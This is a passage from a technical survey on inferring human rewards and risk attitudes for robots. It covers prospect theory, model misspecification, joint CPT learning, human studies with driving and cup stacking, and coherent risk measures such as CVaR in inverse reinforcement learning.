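
Clips involve no chance, so learners that use comparisons between them avoid the inflation in the shortcut example. But they still infer how much better one outcome is than another from an assumption about people's mistakes, and a wrong assumption can distort the learned reward just as badly.

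Suppose people choose a clean pass, which saves 4 seconds, over waiting in 88% of answers, and choose waiting over a bump in 99%. Suppose also that the 1% of answers choosing the bump are slips of attention, which would happen however bad the bump was. With β = 1, the Bradley-Terry model puts the clean pass 2.0 units above waiting and the bump 4.6 units below it. A bump is then as bad as losing about 9 seconds. A robot that maximises the expected value of this reward will squeeze past the pedestrian unless the chance of a bump exceeds 30%.

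The same answers can support a cost of 9 seconds or a cost with no upper limit, depending on the assumption about slips. With the 10% rate of random answers that Christiano and colleagues assumed, the model never predicts more than 95% agreement. Given 99% agreement, the learner would therefore raise the estimated gap as high as the training procedure allows.

In principle, a learner can get the scale without relying on mistakes. The theorem on step-by-step rewards implies that if a person ranked every possible sequence without error, the ranking would determine the total reward up to adding a constant and multiplying by a positive constant. For example, someone who ranks a trip with one bump between a trip with 20 delays and a trip with 21 has shown that a bump is as bad as 20 to 21 delays. But a person whose utility is a curved, increasing function of total reward gives the same ranking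 as someone whose utility is linear, so the ranking doesn't show their caution about gambles. The robot would therefore be risk-neutral in total reward.

Even a perfect measurement of R(o), with loss aversion included, leaves out probability weighting. For the person in the shortcut example, the cost of a bump would be 225. A robot that maximised expected reward would take the shortcut at 1% risk to save 2.3 seconds, where the person would want 9.8. Compared with the person's own choices, this robot is reckless. (Whether it should copy those choices is a separate question.)

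### Simulated people with known biases

The examples so far involve one decision and a known distortion. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, studied sequences of decisions and a wider range of biases. They simulated the people because checking the learner's answer requires the true reward function, which nobody knows for a real person.

The main experiment used 20 random decision problems. Each had ten states and two actions, and each action led to one of two next states with random probabilities. Three of the states carried rewards, each with four possible values, which made 64 candidate reward functions. The learner watched 3, 15 or 30 steps of behaviour and updated its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Chan and colleagues scored it by *log loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward function, so lower is better. A learner that ignores the behaviour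 and gives all 64 candidates equal probability scores log 64, or about 4.2.

Eight simulated biases each altered one part of the formula that a rational planner uses to value actions. Some simulated people were short-sighted, for instance, and others overestimated their control over random events.

When the learner assumed that a biased person was noisily rational (the Boltzmann model with β = 10), its inferences were very poor. In some cases it would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep its prior beliefs, because the wrong model made it confident in the wrong reward. In one example, a person walks to a small reward nearby because they don't look far enough ahead to see a larger one. The learner treats this as evidence that the larger reward is not worth much more. Using the wrong model harmed inference far more than the biases themselves did, since the learner's performance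 varied much less across biases when it modelled the person's bias correctly. Chan and colleagues also found that using the wrong model harmed inference in a simulated driving task.

In many cases, a learner that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than one that assumed noisy rationality. So did a learner that modeled one kind of short-sightedness as another. This is encouraging for using CPT with parameters estimated from other people, although Chan and colleagues did not test CPT-style probability weighting.

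They also found that a bias can help a learner that models it correctly. For seven of the eight biases, at least one setting revealed more about the reward than perfectly rational behaviour did. Optimism helped most. In a small grid world with slippery ice, a rational person steers away from a hole no matter which of two prizes is larger, so the learner can't tell which one they prefer. An optimist risks the hole and heads for the larger prize.

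Chan and colleagues' *prospect bias*, named after prospect theory, was the only bias that never improved inference. It replaces the reward r at each step with log(1 + r) for a gain and −c · log(1 + |r|) for a loss, where c sets the loss aversion, and leaves the probabilities unchanged. A person with this bias therefore behaves exactly like a rational person with a different reward, which may be why the bias added no information. The bias includes only the part of prospect theory that a flexible reward function can represent, so the result is not evidence about probability weighting.

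Their *pessimism* model is closer to the overweighting of bad outcomes. It multiplies the probability of each outcome by exp(ω × value), with a negative ω, and rescales the results so they add up to 1. For the delivery robot in the corridor, a clean pass scores 4 and a bump scores −100. Setting ω = −0.01 turns the 2% chance of a bump into 5.5%, near the 6% that the 1992 function gives. Unlike the CPT weight, the pessimism model's probability changes with the stakes. If the bump scored −200, the model would turn the 2% into 14%, while the CPT weight would still be 6%.

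### How much error the theory allows

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors in its theory of how people choose a learner can tolerate, assuming unlimited data. Their strict standard requires the learned reward to rank all policies (complete rules for what to do in each state) in the same order as the true reward, while their looser one requires only that the two rewards have the same best policies.

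Under the strict standard, a learner that uses the Boltzmann model tolerates errors only in β, which just rescale the reward. Under the looser standard, it tolerates any person who has some chance of taking each action and takes the best one most often. A learner that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour tolerates no error under either standard.

*Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) could describe the Boltzmann model as robust to "at least moderate misspecification" because of the looser result. That robustness covers many kinds of noise, but not risk attitudes. The theorem requires that a person take the best action most often. In the corridor, squeezing past has the higher expected reward, but a person with the median CPT parameters favours waiting, so the requirement isn't met.

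Both these publications leave prospect theory to future work. But the theorem's condition is both necessary and sufficient, and the theorem places no restriction on how the person really chooses, so it applies to data from someone who chooses according to cumulative prospect theory (CPT). A Boltzmann learner with unlimited data from such a person is not guaranteed to find even the best policy. The open question is how much error a learner could tolerate if it assumed CPT itself.

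Another of their theorems comes closest to probability weighting. It concerns a learner that is wrong about the transition probabilities, the chances that an action leads to each next state. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the rewards rank all policies alike. They consider a distance of 0.5 very large, but if the probabilities are even slightly wrong, none of the standard models can guarantee a smaller distance between the learned reward and the true one.

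In the corridor, for example, suppose one reward function scores a clean pass at 4 and a bump at −100, and another scores them at 2 and −2. At a 2% risk of a bump, squeezing past has an expected reward of 1.92 under both, so a learner that assumes this risk predicts the same behaviour for both. But a person who treats the risk as 6% would wait under the first (an expected −2.2) and squeeze past under the second (+1.8).

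The theorem describes the worst case over all reward functions. A learner that starts with a lot of information about the reward will do better. In the shortcut example, the learner was given the value of a second, and its error was large but limited. The theorem also fits CPT imperfectly, because CPT's decision weights depend on how the outcomes rank and need not add up to 1, so they are not just another set of transition probabilities. The theorem is consistent with Chan and colleagues' finding that roughly correct theories often work well, because that finding is an average over 64 candidate rewards in problems that were not designed to be difficult.

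## Learning the reward and the prospect-theory parameters together

An expected-utility learner mistakes risk attitudes for values because it can adjust nothing except the reward. Tung and colleagues therefore add the parameters of CPT to the model and estimate everything from the same choices. Their learner keeps the Bradley-Terry formula and changes only the value that goes into it:

V(A) = Σᵢ πᵢ v(θ·φ(oᵢ) − r)

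Here r is the reference point. The learner has to find the reward weights θ, the two exponents of v, the loss aversion λ, and the curvature of the weighting function at the same time.

### The algorithm

The corridor example shows what the program does with one comparison.

1. It simulates each action many times. Each run produces a list of features, and the runs together form the action's lottery. Suppose that 50 runs of squeezing past produce 49 clean passes and one bump.
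2. It scores every run with its current guess of θ, ranks the scores and computes the CPT value of each action. With weights of 1 and −100 and the 1992 parameters, squeezing past is worth about −5.1 and waiting is worth 0.
3. It puts the difference into the Bradley-Terry formula. At β = 1, the model predicts that the person favours waiting 99.4% of the time.
4. It compares such predictions with the recorded answers, adjusts θ and the CPT parameters together to make the answers more probable, and goes back to step 2.

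In step 4 the program minimises the sum of −log P(chosen over rejected) over all comparisons. If the person chooses waiting, that answer adds 0.006 to the sum. If they choose squeezing past, it adds 5.1, and the program shifts the parameters towards values that describe a bolder person or a milder bump.

The expected-utility learner is a special case of the joint learner. When every exponent and λ are set to 1, the decision weights equal the probabilities and the reference point cancels out of the comparison. The joint learner can therefore always fit the training data at least as well, but it can also fit noise in the data.

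### Costs and weak points

Simulation takes most of the computing. Tung and colleagues' experiment used seven actions with 50 runs each, so every scene needed 350 runs. The program can store the features and reuse them, since a new guess of θ changes only the scores. It has to rank the scores again after every change, because the ranking determines the decision weights, but sorting 50 numbers takes little computing.

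Fitting the reward and the CPT parameters together is harder than fitting a linear reward for an expected-utility learner. The expected-utility fit is a logistic regression, which has no false minima where the search can get stuck, but the CPT loss may have them. The slope of the CPT loss also jumps when two outcomes swap ranks, and becomes infinite when an outcome lands exactly on the reference point. A careful programmer would start the search from several places and check that the answers agree.

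Rare events cause a subtler problem. If the true chance of a collision is 1%, about 60% of sets of 50 simulated runs contain no collision, and the rest give an estimate of 2% or more. These errors average out for an expected-utility learner, because the mean estimate is still 1%, but they don't after probability weighting. With the 1992 function for losses, a 1% risk should get a weight of 4.0%, but the average weight across many such sets is only 2.8%. The learner would then have to attribute the person's caution to another parameter, such as a larger penalty for a collision. More runs reduce this bias but require proportionally more computation.

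The simulator's probabilities also have to match the ones the person believed, or the algorithm will count the difference as part of the person's risk attitude.

Even when the odds are known exactly, some choices don't distinguish the collision weight from loss aversion (λ). If waiting is the reference point, a weight of −100 with λ = 2.25 predicts the same choices between waiting and squeezing past as a weight of −251 with no loss aversion.

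### A test with simulated users

Tung and colleagues tested the joint learner on a robot moving among simulated pedestrians. The scenes include corridors, doorways, intersections and open spaces, and situations such as a head-on encounter or a group blocking the way. The pedestrians follow a *social force model*, in which each walker is pulled towards a goal and pushed away from other people and obstacles. The robot can go forward, slow down, stop, turn left or right, or veer left or right while moving forward.

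The true reward gives 0.30 to progress towards the goal, 0.10 to the smallest distance from a pedestrian and 0.05 to smoothness. It subtracts 0.20 for making pedestrians swerve and 0.25 for each collision. Three kinds of simulated user chose between pairs of actions based on this reward. The first maximised its expected value. The second, which Tung and colleagues label "T&K", used the median CPT parameters from 1992. The third, "Strong", had exponents of 0.80 in the gain-loss function, a loss aversion of 3 and exponents of 0.50 in the weighting function.

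Tung and colleagues trained an expected-utility learner and a joint CPT learner on each user's choices, and repeated the experiment with five random seeds. They had both learners pick actions in new scenes and measured *action regret*, the value of the action the user would have picked minus the value of the action the learner picked.

With the two CPT users, the joint learner's regret fell steadily as the number of comparisons grew, while the expected-utility learner's regret stayed higher. With the expected-utility user, the expected-utility learner had lower regret. Tung and colleagues attribute this to the joint learner's extra parameters, which make it need more data. Because the joint learner can represent an expected-utility user exactly, its disadvantage should shrink as the data grow.

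They call the results preliminary and leave tests with people to future work. The simulation also avoids several of the difficulties above. The user and the learner both use the same 50 runs as the lottery, so they work with the same probabilities, and the user follows the formula that the learner is fitting.

### What low regret measures

Tung and colleagues conclude that the joint learner can separate reward weights from risk sensitivity. Regret isn't a direct test of this, because it is computed from the simulated user's own valuation, which includes loss aversion and probability weighting.

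In the corridor example, a learner with a less accurate reward can have lower regret. The user's true collision weight is −100, and the user wants the robot to wait. An expected-utility learner that has found the true weight will squeeze past, because the expected reward of doing so is 1.92, and its regret is 5.1. One that has learned a weight of −300 will wait, and its regret is zero. A direct test of the reward's accuracy would compare the learned θ with the true one, or use the learned reward at levels of risk that the training choices did not cover.

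A third learner, with a gain-loss function but undistorted probabilities, would also have helped by showing how much of the improvement depends on weighting probabilities. That is the part of CPT that a more flexible reward function can't reproduce.

The label "T&K" is also slightly misleading. Tung and colleagues list both of the 1992 exponents for probability weighting but put them into Prelec's formula, and write it with a single exponent, so it is unclear whether losses use 0.61 or 0.69. Either choice gives rare losses more weight than Tversky and Kahneman found:

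| Stated risk | 1992 function (0.69) | Prelec's formula (0.69) | Prelec's formula (0.61) | Prelec's formula (0.50, "Strong") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.0% | 5.7% | 7.9% | 11.7% |
| 2% | 6.2% | 7.7% | 10.0% | 13.8% |

If losses use 0.61, the supposedly typical user gives a 1% risk almost twice the weight that the 1992 estimates imply. This extra sensitivity to rare losses probably makes the joint learner's advantage look larger. The 2% row is the relevant one for this experiment, because one run in 50 is a 2% risk.

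### Joint learning from demonstrations

Tian, Sun and Tomizuka (2020) had earlier learned a reward and a weighting function from demonstrations instead of comparisons. *Bounded Risk-Sensitive Markov Games* simulates two people leaving a room through different doors without bumping into each other. Each person is uncertain only about what the other will do. Some of the simulated people expect the other person to give way, and some expect them to push ahead.

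The learner used 100 pairs of recorded paths to infer 25 reward weights for each person, the curvature of the weighting function, and how each person reasoned about the other. It identified the reasoning correctly in 86% of cases for one person and 92% for the other. The learned rewards had an average correlation of 0.88 with the true rewards, compared with 0.54 for a risk-neutral learner.

This is more direct evidence that a joint learner can recover a reward than regret is. But the comparison isolates the effect of leaving out probability weights less well, because the risk-neutral learner also did not model how people reason about each other. That may have caused some of its errors.

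The method also can't represent outcomes that are far worse than others. To guarantee that their calculations converge, Tian and colleagues require every reward to be at least 1, so there are no losses and no loss aversion to learn. A collision earns the minimum of 1. They also cap the best reward, which in their set-up, with a discount factor of 0.9, for instance, can be only about 1.6 times the reward for a collision. This range is much too narrow for a delivery robot's problem, where a bump may be many times worse than a delay.

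### How well CPT predicts people around robots

Evidence from real people comes mainly from the driving and cup-stacking studies by Kwon and colleagues. Kwon's team gave the robot the value of each outcome to the person, in dollars or points, so the studies test whether CPT predicts choices when the reward is known and don't test reward learning.

In the yellow-light study, Kwon and colleagues tested both a 5% and a 95% chance of a red light, and gave participants either eight seconds or unlimited time to answer. They reported in a 2021 version of the paper that between 55% and 80% of participants stopped in each condition. With 30 people, 55% is indistinguishable from an even split. When they instead made one option much better on average, participants chose it 93% of the time, so the theory of choice matters most when the options are close in average value.

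Kwon and colleagues fitted two models to the answers, the Boltzmann model with expected reward and a version with CPT values. They measured the fit by the *KL divergence*, which is zero when the predicted and actual shares agree, so a more negative logarithm means a better fit. The logarithm averaged −5.7 for the CPT model and −3.3 for the expected-reward model. In a typical condition, these values correspond to errors of roughly 4 and 13 percentage points in the predicted share of drivers who stopped. All of the CPT model's advantage came from the 5% risk, where most drivers stopped although accelerating was better on average. The two models did equally well at the 95% risk.

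These numbers are little evidence of how well the models predict new choices, because Kwon and colleagues fitted and scored them on the same choices. Each condition has two options, so a model only has to match the share of drivers who chose one of them. The CPT model has six adjustable parameters, counting the inverse temperature, and the expected-reward model has one. The expected-reward model also never predicts that a majority will choose the option that is worse on average. Most drivers did choose that option when they stopped at the 5% light, so the CPT model was almost certain to fit better.

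In a follow-up simulation, Kwon and colleagues invented drivers who accelerated towards a light that would turn red 95% of the time. The CPT model was flexible enough to fit these reckless drivers well too. The researchers acknowledge that the additional parameters could lead to overfitting when data are scarce.

The reported significance is also hard to interpret. Kwon and colleagues drew 30 sets of parameters for each fitted model, and their tests appear to treat these sets as the observations. The online cup study had 50 participants, but the degrees of freedom in its test correspond to 30 observations. Such a test measures variation between draws rather than between people, so drawing more sets would make the result look more certain even with no new data from participants.

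### Stacking cups with a robot

In the cup study, a person and a robot arm build a tower together. A stable tower earns 20 points and never falls. A quicker design earns 105 points if it stands, but it collapses 80% of the time and then earns nothing, according to Stanford AI Lab's *modeling risky humans*. The quick tower is therefore worth 21 points on average.

Of the 50 people who answered online, 84% preferred the stable tower. The CPT model fitted this share almost perfectly, with a log KL divergence of −8.7. The expected-reward model had a log KL divergence of −1.3, about the same as for a coin toss (−1.4).

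Ten people then worked with the actual robot arm. They practised ten times to learn how often each tower fell, then built one tower with the robot using each model. They chose the stable tower in 75% of trials. The robot with the expected-reward model predicted that they would build the quick one and often reached for the same cup as its partner. With the CPT model, the pair finished sooner and the robot's arm travelled less far. Both differences were statistically significant, this time in a test that compared people. Participants also rated this robot as more efficient, though their preference for working with it was only marginally significant.

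The lab study shows that a correct prediction helps a robot stay out of its partner's way, but not that the prediction has to come from CPT. A robot that had just counted the online answers would also have predicted the stable tower.

Someone with an accurate view of the odds can also prefer the stable tower. The quick tower is worth only one more point on average, so a small additional motive is enough to reverse the choice. For example, an expected-utility maximiser will build the stable tower if the enjoyment of seeing it stand is worth more than 1.25 points to them. A robot given only the number of points would treat that enjoyment as caution.

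### Borrowing parameters from a textbook

A designer could fix the CPT parameters at the 1992 medians and learn only the reward. This would avoid most of the difficulties of joint learning. The cup study is a good test of this approach because the points are known and a calculation with the medians requires no fitting.

With zero points as the reference point, the stable tower is worth 20^0.88, or about 14.0. A success with the quick tower is worth 105^0.88, or about 60.1. Its 20% probability gets a weight of 26%, so the quick tower is worth about 15.7. The quick tower is therefore worth more under the medians, but only 16% of people chose it online. At β = 1, the medians predict that 85% of people would choose it. The expected-reward model predicts 73%, which is closer to the observed share.

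Probability weighting causes the error. If the model treated the 20% chance as 20%, it would value the quick tower at only 12.0 and correctly favour the stable one. Because the unlikely outcome here is a win, the extra weight makes the model favour the riskier tower rather than the safer one. Tung and colleagues' "Strong" user would also build the quick tower, valuing it at 11.6 and the stable one at 11.0, despite being more sensitive to risk. Loss aversion has no effect here because nobody can lose points. Tian and colleagues found a similar reversal in their simulated room, where the same CPT parameters made some people more willing to give way and others less.

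The participants learned the odds from videos or practice, which could explain part of the failure, because people who learn this way often give less weight to rare outcomes. A different reference point could also explain it. If people take the 20 points for granted, a collapse is a loss of 20 and a success is a gain of 85. With the same medians, the quick tower is then worth −8.0 and the stable one 0, so the model predicts what most people did.

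The designer needs to know people's choices to know which reference point to use, so this fix doesn't count as a prediction. A complete model of a person therefore needs more than four parameters from a textbook. It also needs the reference point, which matters at least as much and isn't included in tables of median parameter values.

The medians do better on a maze game. This is the only part of Kwon and colleagues' work that fits a model to one set of choices and tests it on another. Seventeen people went through two mazes. There was a 5% chance that the maze secretly used a different set of rewards, and the players could see both sets. They fitted each player's parameters on one maze and used them to predict the player's path through the other. The CPT model predicted these paths significantly better than the expected-reward model.

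At one fork in the test maze, 12 of the 17 people gave up a certain reward of 2 for a 5% chance of 25. At another, 15 of the 17 chose a reward of 0.9 that could rise slightly over a reward of 1.6 with a 5% chance of losing 10. Most people therefore accepted a lower expected reward at both forks, to take a risk at the first and to avoid one at the second. The 1992 median parameters predict both choices if each fork is treated separately, with zero as the reference point. They give the 5% chance a weight of 13% for a gain and 11% for a loss.

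The maze study is better evidence for CPT than either of the other studies, although it had only 17 players and one test maze. A walk through a single maze contains only a few real decisions, so the fitted parameters probably don't describe any player precisely. CPT may have done better because its general shape suits gambles with a small chance of a large gain or loss.

The medians are more useful to a designer as a starting point than as fixed settings. A learning program can begin with them and adjust them as the person answers more questions. It would then behave like the textbook model when it has little data and like the joint learner when it has a lot. But the cup study shows that starting from the medians can be worse than assuming no risk attitude.

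### Partners whose risk attitude is unknown

A robot working with a new partner has no record of that person's choices, so it has to learn their risk attitude during the task. *Risk-Sensitive Theory of Mind* (Smith and Zhang, 2025) presents a method that lets an artificial agent adapt to a partner whose risk sensitivity is unknown. In simulations, the agent coordinated better with its partner, followed the partner's risk preferences more closely, and was more predictable than an agent that assumed the partner was rational.

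A robot can adapt to its partner in a simple way by keeping several candidate models of the person and updating their probabilities by Bayes' rule. Suppose the robot in the corridor initially assigns equal probability to a risk-neutral model and a CPT model with the 1992 medians, both with a collision weight of −100. The person has a 13% chance of favouring waiting under the risk-neutral model and a 99.4% chance under the CPT model. If the person favours waiting, the probability of the CPT model rises from 50% to 89%.

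The list of candidates limits how accurate the update can be. A risk-neutral person with a collision weight of −300 would also wait with a probability of 89%, and if the list left out such a person, the robot would mistake their dislike of collisions for a risk attitude. Adapting to an unknown risk attitude is much easier when the robot already knows what its partner wants.

Smith and Zhang measured the harm done by a wrong guess in a second, short paper, published in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025). They trained policies for partners with a range of CPT parameters, without using any human data. Their method adjusts its estimate of an action's value towards the CPT value of what could follow, rather than towards the average as ordinary reinforcement learning does, so a single training procedure can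 produce cautious or bold partners.

In the experiment, 38 people each played seven games in which a person and a robot pursued a target together and could take risks. The robot assumed its partner was either risk-averse or risk-seeking, and the assumption was right for some people and wrong for others. When it was wrong, the teams earned less reward, completed fewer tasks and took longer. People also trusted the robot less, and their trust declined over time. Under the wrong assumption, teams took more risks if the person was risk-averse and fewer if the person was risk-seeking, contrary to the person's preferences.

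The people in this study may not have differed in their risk attitudes. To make some of them cautious, Smith and Zhang told them that a large penalty was likely, and they told the others that a small penalty was unlikely. An expected-utility maximiser would also be more cautious if a large penalty were likely. Smith and Zhang also excluded eight people who did not behave as the instructions intended, so the remaining participants fitted the two types better than an ordinary group would. The results are therefore about robots that misjudge how cautious their partner will be, whatever the reason for the caution.

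Smith and Zhang conclude that a robot should plan for the possibility that its model of its partner's risk attitude is wrong. They did not test a robot that assumes a risk-neutral partner, so their experiment does not show whether modeling the risk attitude wrongly does more harm than not modeling it.

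## Inferring a coherent risk measure from demonstrations

A CPT model requires the designer to choose a reference point and curves for outcomes and probabilities, and a poor choice of any of them can make its predictions inaccurate. In *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Coherent Risk Models*, Majumdar, Singh and colleagues (2017) instead used a model from finance. They assumed only that a person's way of judging uncertain costs obeys four rules, and they searched for one that obeys those rules and fits what the person did. In *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017) extended the method to people who plan several steps ahead.

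### The four axioms and CVaR

Both teams work with costs instead of rewards. In the corridor, a clean pass then costs −4, a bump costs 100 and waiting costs 0. A *risk measure* is a rule that turns an uncertain cost into one number, and the person picks the action with the lowest number. The expected cost is the simplest example. A risk measure is *coherent* if it satisfies four axioms:

- **Monotonicity:** if one plan never costs more than another, whatever happens, its risk is no higher.
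- **Translation invariance:** adding a certain cost of 10 to every outcome adds exactly 10 to the risk.
- **Positive homogeneity:** doubling every cost doubles the risk.
- **Subadditivity:** the risk of two uncertain costs taken together is at most the sum of their separate risks, so diversifying never hurts.

Artzner, Delbaen, Eber and Heath proposed these axioms in 1999 as standards for rational risk assessment, so whether drivers or pedestrians obey them is an empirical question.

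The axioms exclude some familiar rules, including *value-at-risk*. A plan's 95% value-at-risk is the cost it does not exceed in 95% of cases. A delivery with a 4% chance of an accident costing 100 has a value-at-risk of zero. Two such independent deliveries have a 7.8% chance of at least one accident, so their joint value-at-risk is 100, which violates subadditivity.

*Conditional value-at-risk* (CVaR), the average cost over a chosen worst fraction α of cases, is a coherent risk measure. If 100 runs of squeezing past the pedestrian produce two bumps and 98 clean passes, then for α = 10% the worst ten runs are the two bumps and eight of the clean passes. Their average cost is (200 − 32) / 10 = 16.8. Waiting costs 0, so a person who judges by CVaR at this α waits. At α = 100% the CVaR is the expected cost, −1.92, and the person squeezes past. The choice switches at α = 52%, where the cost of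 the two bumps cancels the gains from 50 clean passes. Engineers also use CVaR as an objective when they train cautious policies.

### A set of probabilities instead of one

A theorem by Artzner and his co-authors gives every coherent risk measure the same form:

ρ(Z) = the maximum, over all q in P, of Σᵢ qᵢ Zᵢ

Z is the uncertain cost, q is a probability distribution over the outcomes, and P is a set of such distributions called the *risk envelope*. The set must be closed and convex, where convex means that it contains every mixture of its members. The person acts as if they computed the expected cost under every distribution in the envelope and used the highest.

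CVaR at 10% corresponds to an envelope in which each outcome's probability can be up to ten times its stated value, so the chance of a bump can be anything from 0 to 20%. The worst case is 20%, which gives 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 4, again 16.8. A person whose envelope contains only the true distribution is risk-neutral, while a person whose envelope contains every distribution looks only at the worst possible outcome.

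Learning someone's risk attitude therefore means finding a set of distributions, and the learner doesn't have to choose a formula in advance. The set doesn't have to contain the true distribution, which matters in the driving experiments.

The envelope also covers cases where nobody knows the odds. In the *Ellsberg paradox*, Urn 1 holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and Urn 2 holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Most people choose to draw from Urn 1 when offered $10 for a red ball, and they still choose Urn 1 when offered $10 for a black ball. No single belief about Urn 2 explains both choices, because the first implies that fewer than half its balls are red and the second implies that fewer than half are black.

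An envelope explains them easily. Suppose the person allows for anything between 40 and 60 red balls in Urn 2. The worst case for a bet on red is 40 red balls, worth $4 on average, and the worst case for a bet on black is 40 black balls, also worth $4. Urn 1 is worth $5 either way. Economists call this dislike of unknown odds *ambiguity aversion*. The CPT weighting formulas that reward learners use can't reproduce it on their own, since they need a probability as input. (Tversky and Kahneman's full theory can attach weights directly to events.)

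Singh and colleagues count it as an advantage that one model covers both risk and ambiguity, but the envelope doesn't show which of the two explains a person's choices. A person who treats the chance of a bump as anything up to 20% may know that it is 2% and be very cautious, or may have no idea what it is. If the robot displayed the true odds, probably only the person who didn't know them would relax.

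### Ruling out distributions

Majumdar and colleagues start with every possible distribution and use each observed action to rule some out. In an invented example where the learner already knows the cost function, a driver chooses a gap of d metres behind another car. If that car keeps going, the cost is d², because the driver wants to stay close. If it brakes, the cost is 100 + (10 − d)². A driver who assigns braking a probability of q minimises expected cost at d = 10q, so a risk-neutral driver who knows that the car ahead brakes 30% of the time keeps a gap of 3 metres.

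Suppose the program sees a gap of 6 metres.

1. It looks for distributions under which a slightly larger or smaller gap would not lower the expected cost. The only one is q = 60%.
2. It computes the expected cost of the observed gap under that distribution, 0.4 × 36 + 0.6 × 116 = 84. With more than two outcomes, many distributions can pass the first step, and the program takes the one with the highest expected cost.
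3. It discards every distribution that makes the observed gap cost more than 84. Under a braking probability of q the gap costs 36 + 80q, so everything above 60% goes.
4. It moves on to the next observed action and cuts the remaining set again.

A driver whose envelope included 80% would have left a larger gap. Steps 1 and 2 form a *linear program*, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly and exactly. Taking the highest cost in step 2 ensures that the program never discards a distribution in the true envelope, provided that the driver chose the best action.

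The remaining range is 0 to 60%, even if the driver's true range is 50% to 60%. Braking is always the worse event in this example, so only the upper end affects the driver's choice. The lower end would affect it only in a situation where braking is better for the driver, for instance when the driver has fallen far behind and wants to catch up. *Active Learning for Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) studies how a learner could choose which situations to ask about.

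For this reason, Singh and colleagues prove a guarantee about the learner's predictions rather than the envelope itself. Given infinitely many optimal demonstrations whose starting points densely cover the region of interest, the learner predicts the person's actions exactly. The proof requires a cost that is strictly convex in the action (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point). Without convexity, the remaining set still contains the true envelope, but whether the predictions converge is an open problem. In a simulation with three possible outcomes, the remaining set was close to the true envelope after about 20 demonstrations.

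This version of the method doesn't allow for human error. If the driver carelessly lets the gap shrink to 3 metres once, the program discards everything above 30% and can't restore it when the driver returns to 6 metres. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm can't undo a cut, so it also fails when someone changes their driving style.

### When the costs are unknown too

Usually the learner also has to find the cost function. Singh and colleagues write it as a weighted sum of features, as in the reward functions above, with positive weights that add up to 1. Fixing the total doesn't limit which choices the model can represent, since by positive homogeneity multiplying all costs by the same positive number never changes a choice. The expected cost now contains products of two unknowns, a probability and a feature weight, and a linear program can't handle them.

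Their solution is to treat each product as a single unknown. Suppose that the leader brakes with probability 60%, and that the driver gives a weight of 0.75 to the gap and 0.25 to the danger of a collision. The products are:

| | Gap | Danger of collision | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader brakes | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Leader keeps going | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| **Column total** | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 |

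The program searches over tables like this one and rules out those that don't fit the driver's actions. It can predict behaviour directly from the remaining tables. To separate beliefs from values, it sums the rows to get the probabilities and the columns to get the weights.

This recovery is approximate, because the linear program also accepts tables that aren't products of probabilities and weights. For example, a table with rows (0.35, 0.25) and (0.40, 0) has the same totals. But in that table a collision matters only if the leader brakes, which no single set of weights can express. Singh and colleagues suggest checking that the weights computed from the different remaining tables agree closely, and that each table is nearly an exact product. In a simulation with 200 demonstrations and three features, the estimated weights clustered tightly around the true ones.

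Majumdar and colleagues used another approach in their driving study. The leader chose a new manoeuvre every two seconds and held it, so for most of that time the driver was reacting to something that had already happened. The program learned the cost weights (the driver's values) from these stretches, where no chance was involved. It then learned the envelope (the driver's risk attitude) from the moments just before each new manoeuvre, when the driver had to prepare for several possibilities. This approach depends on the driver's reactions revealing their values, and it is doubtful that they reveal how much the driver wants to avoid a collision if the driver never comes near one.

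### Several steps and noisy drivers

The pruning method fails when a driver plans more than one manoeuvre ahead. The best action then depends on what the driver would have done after each manoeuvre the leader might make, but the learner observes only the driver's response to the manoeuvre the leader did make. Singh and colleagues found that filling in the missing plans turns the linear program into an intractable problem, so they switched to maximum likelihood.

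They gave the envelope a fixed number of flat faces and let the program learn how far to push each one inwards. In their experiment, the faces are lower and upper limits on the probability of each of the leader's four manoeuvres, so the envelope has eight adjustable numbers. The driver's choice follows the Boltzmann model, but with each option's expected cost replaced by its risk, including the risk of what may follow it.

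The options are 15 typical sequences of steering and pedal movements, which the program finds by clustering the driver's recordings, with five coarser ones for the second stage of the plan. The program then adjusts the envelope and the cost weights together to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

A careless choice by the driver now counts as improbable and no longer rules out distributions permanently. In exchange, Singh and colleagues give up both guarantees. The learned envelope may exclude distributions that the driver takes seriously, and no theorem ensures that the predictions converge.

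### Ten drivers in a simulator

Singh and colleagues tested the method on ten people in a realistic driving simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. Each person had to follow an erratic lead car as closely as possible without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds the lead car did nothing, accelerated or braked, each with probability 0.3, or changed lanes with probability 0.1. The participants knew the four manoeuvres and their timing but not the probabilities.

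The risk-sensitive learner trained on about one minute of each person's driving and then predicted 51 later segments of 1.5 seconds each. It was compared with a risk-neutral learner that used the same cost features and the leader's true probabilities. The risk-sensitive learner's extra parameters gave it an automatic advantage in the yellow-light study, but not here, because the test segments were new.

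The table shows the percentage by which the risk-sensitive learner reduced the average prediction error for each driver. It starts with the driver for whom predictions of the distance behind the leader improved most.

| Driver | Distance behind the leader | Sideways distance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22.0% | 22.2% |
| 9 | 18.6% | 16.3% |
| 6 | 14.9% | 9.5% |
| 5 | 13.3% | 4.8% |
| 10 | 10.1% | 21.4% |
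| 8 | 9.7% | 7.3% |
| 1 | 7.5% | 10.7% |
| 7 | 3.9% | 8.4% |
| 3 | 3.3% | −2.7% |
| 4 | 2.6% | 12.0% |

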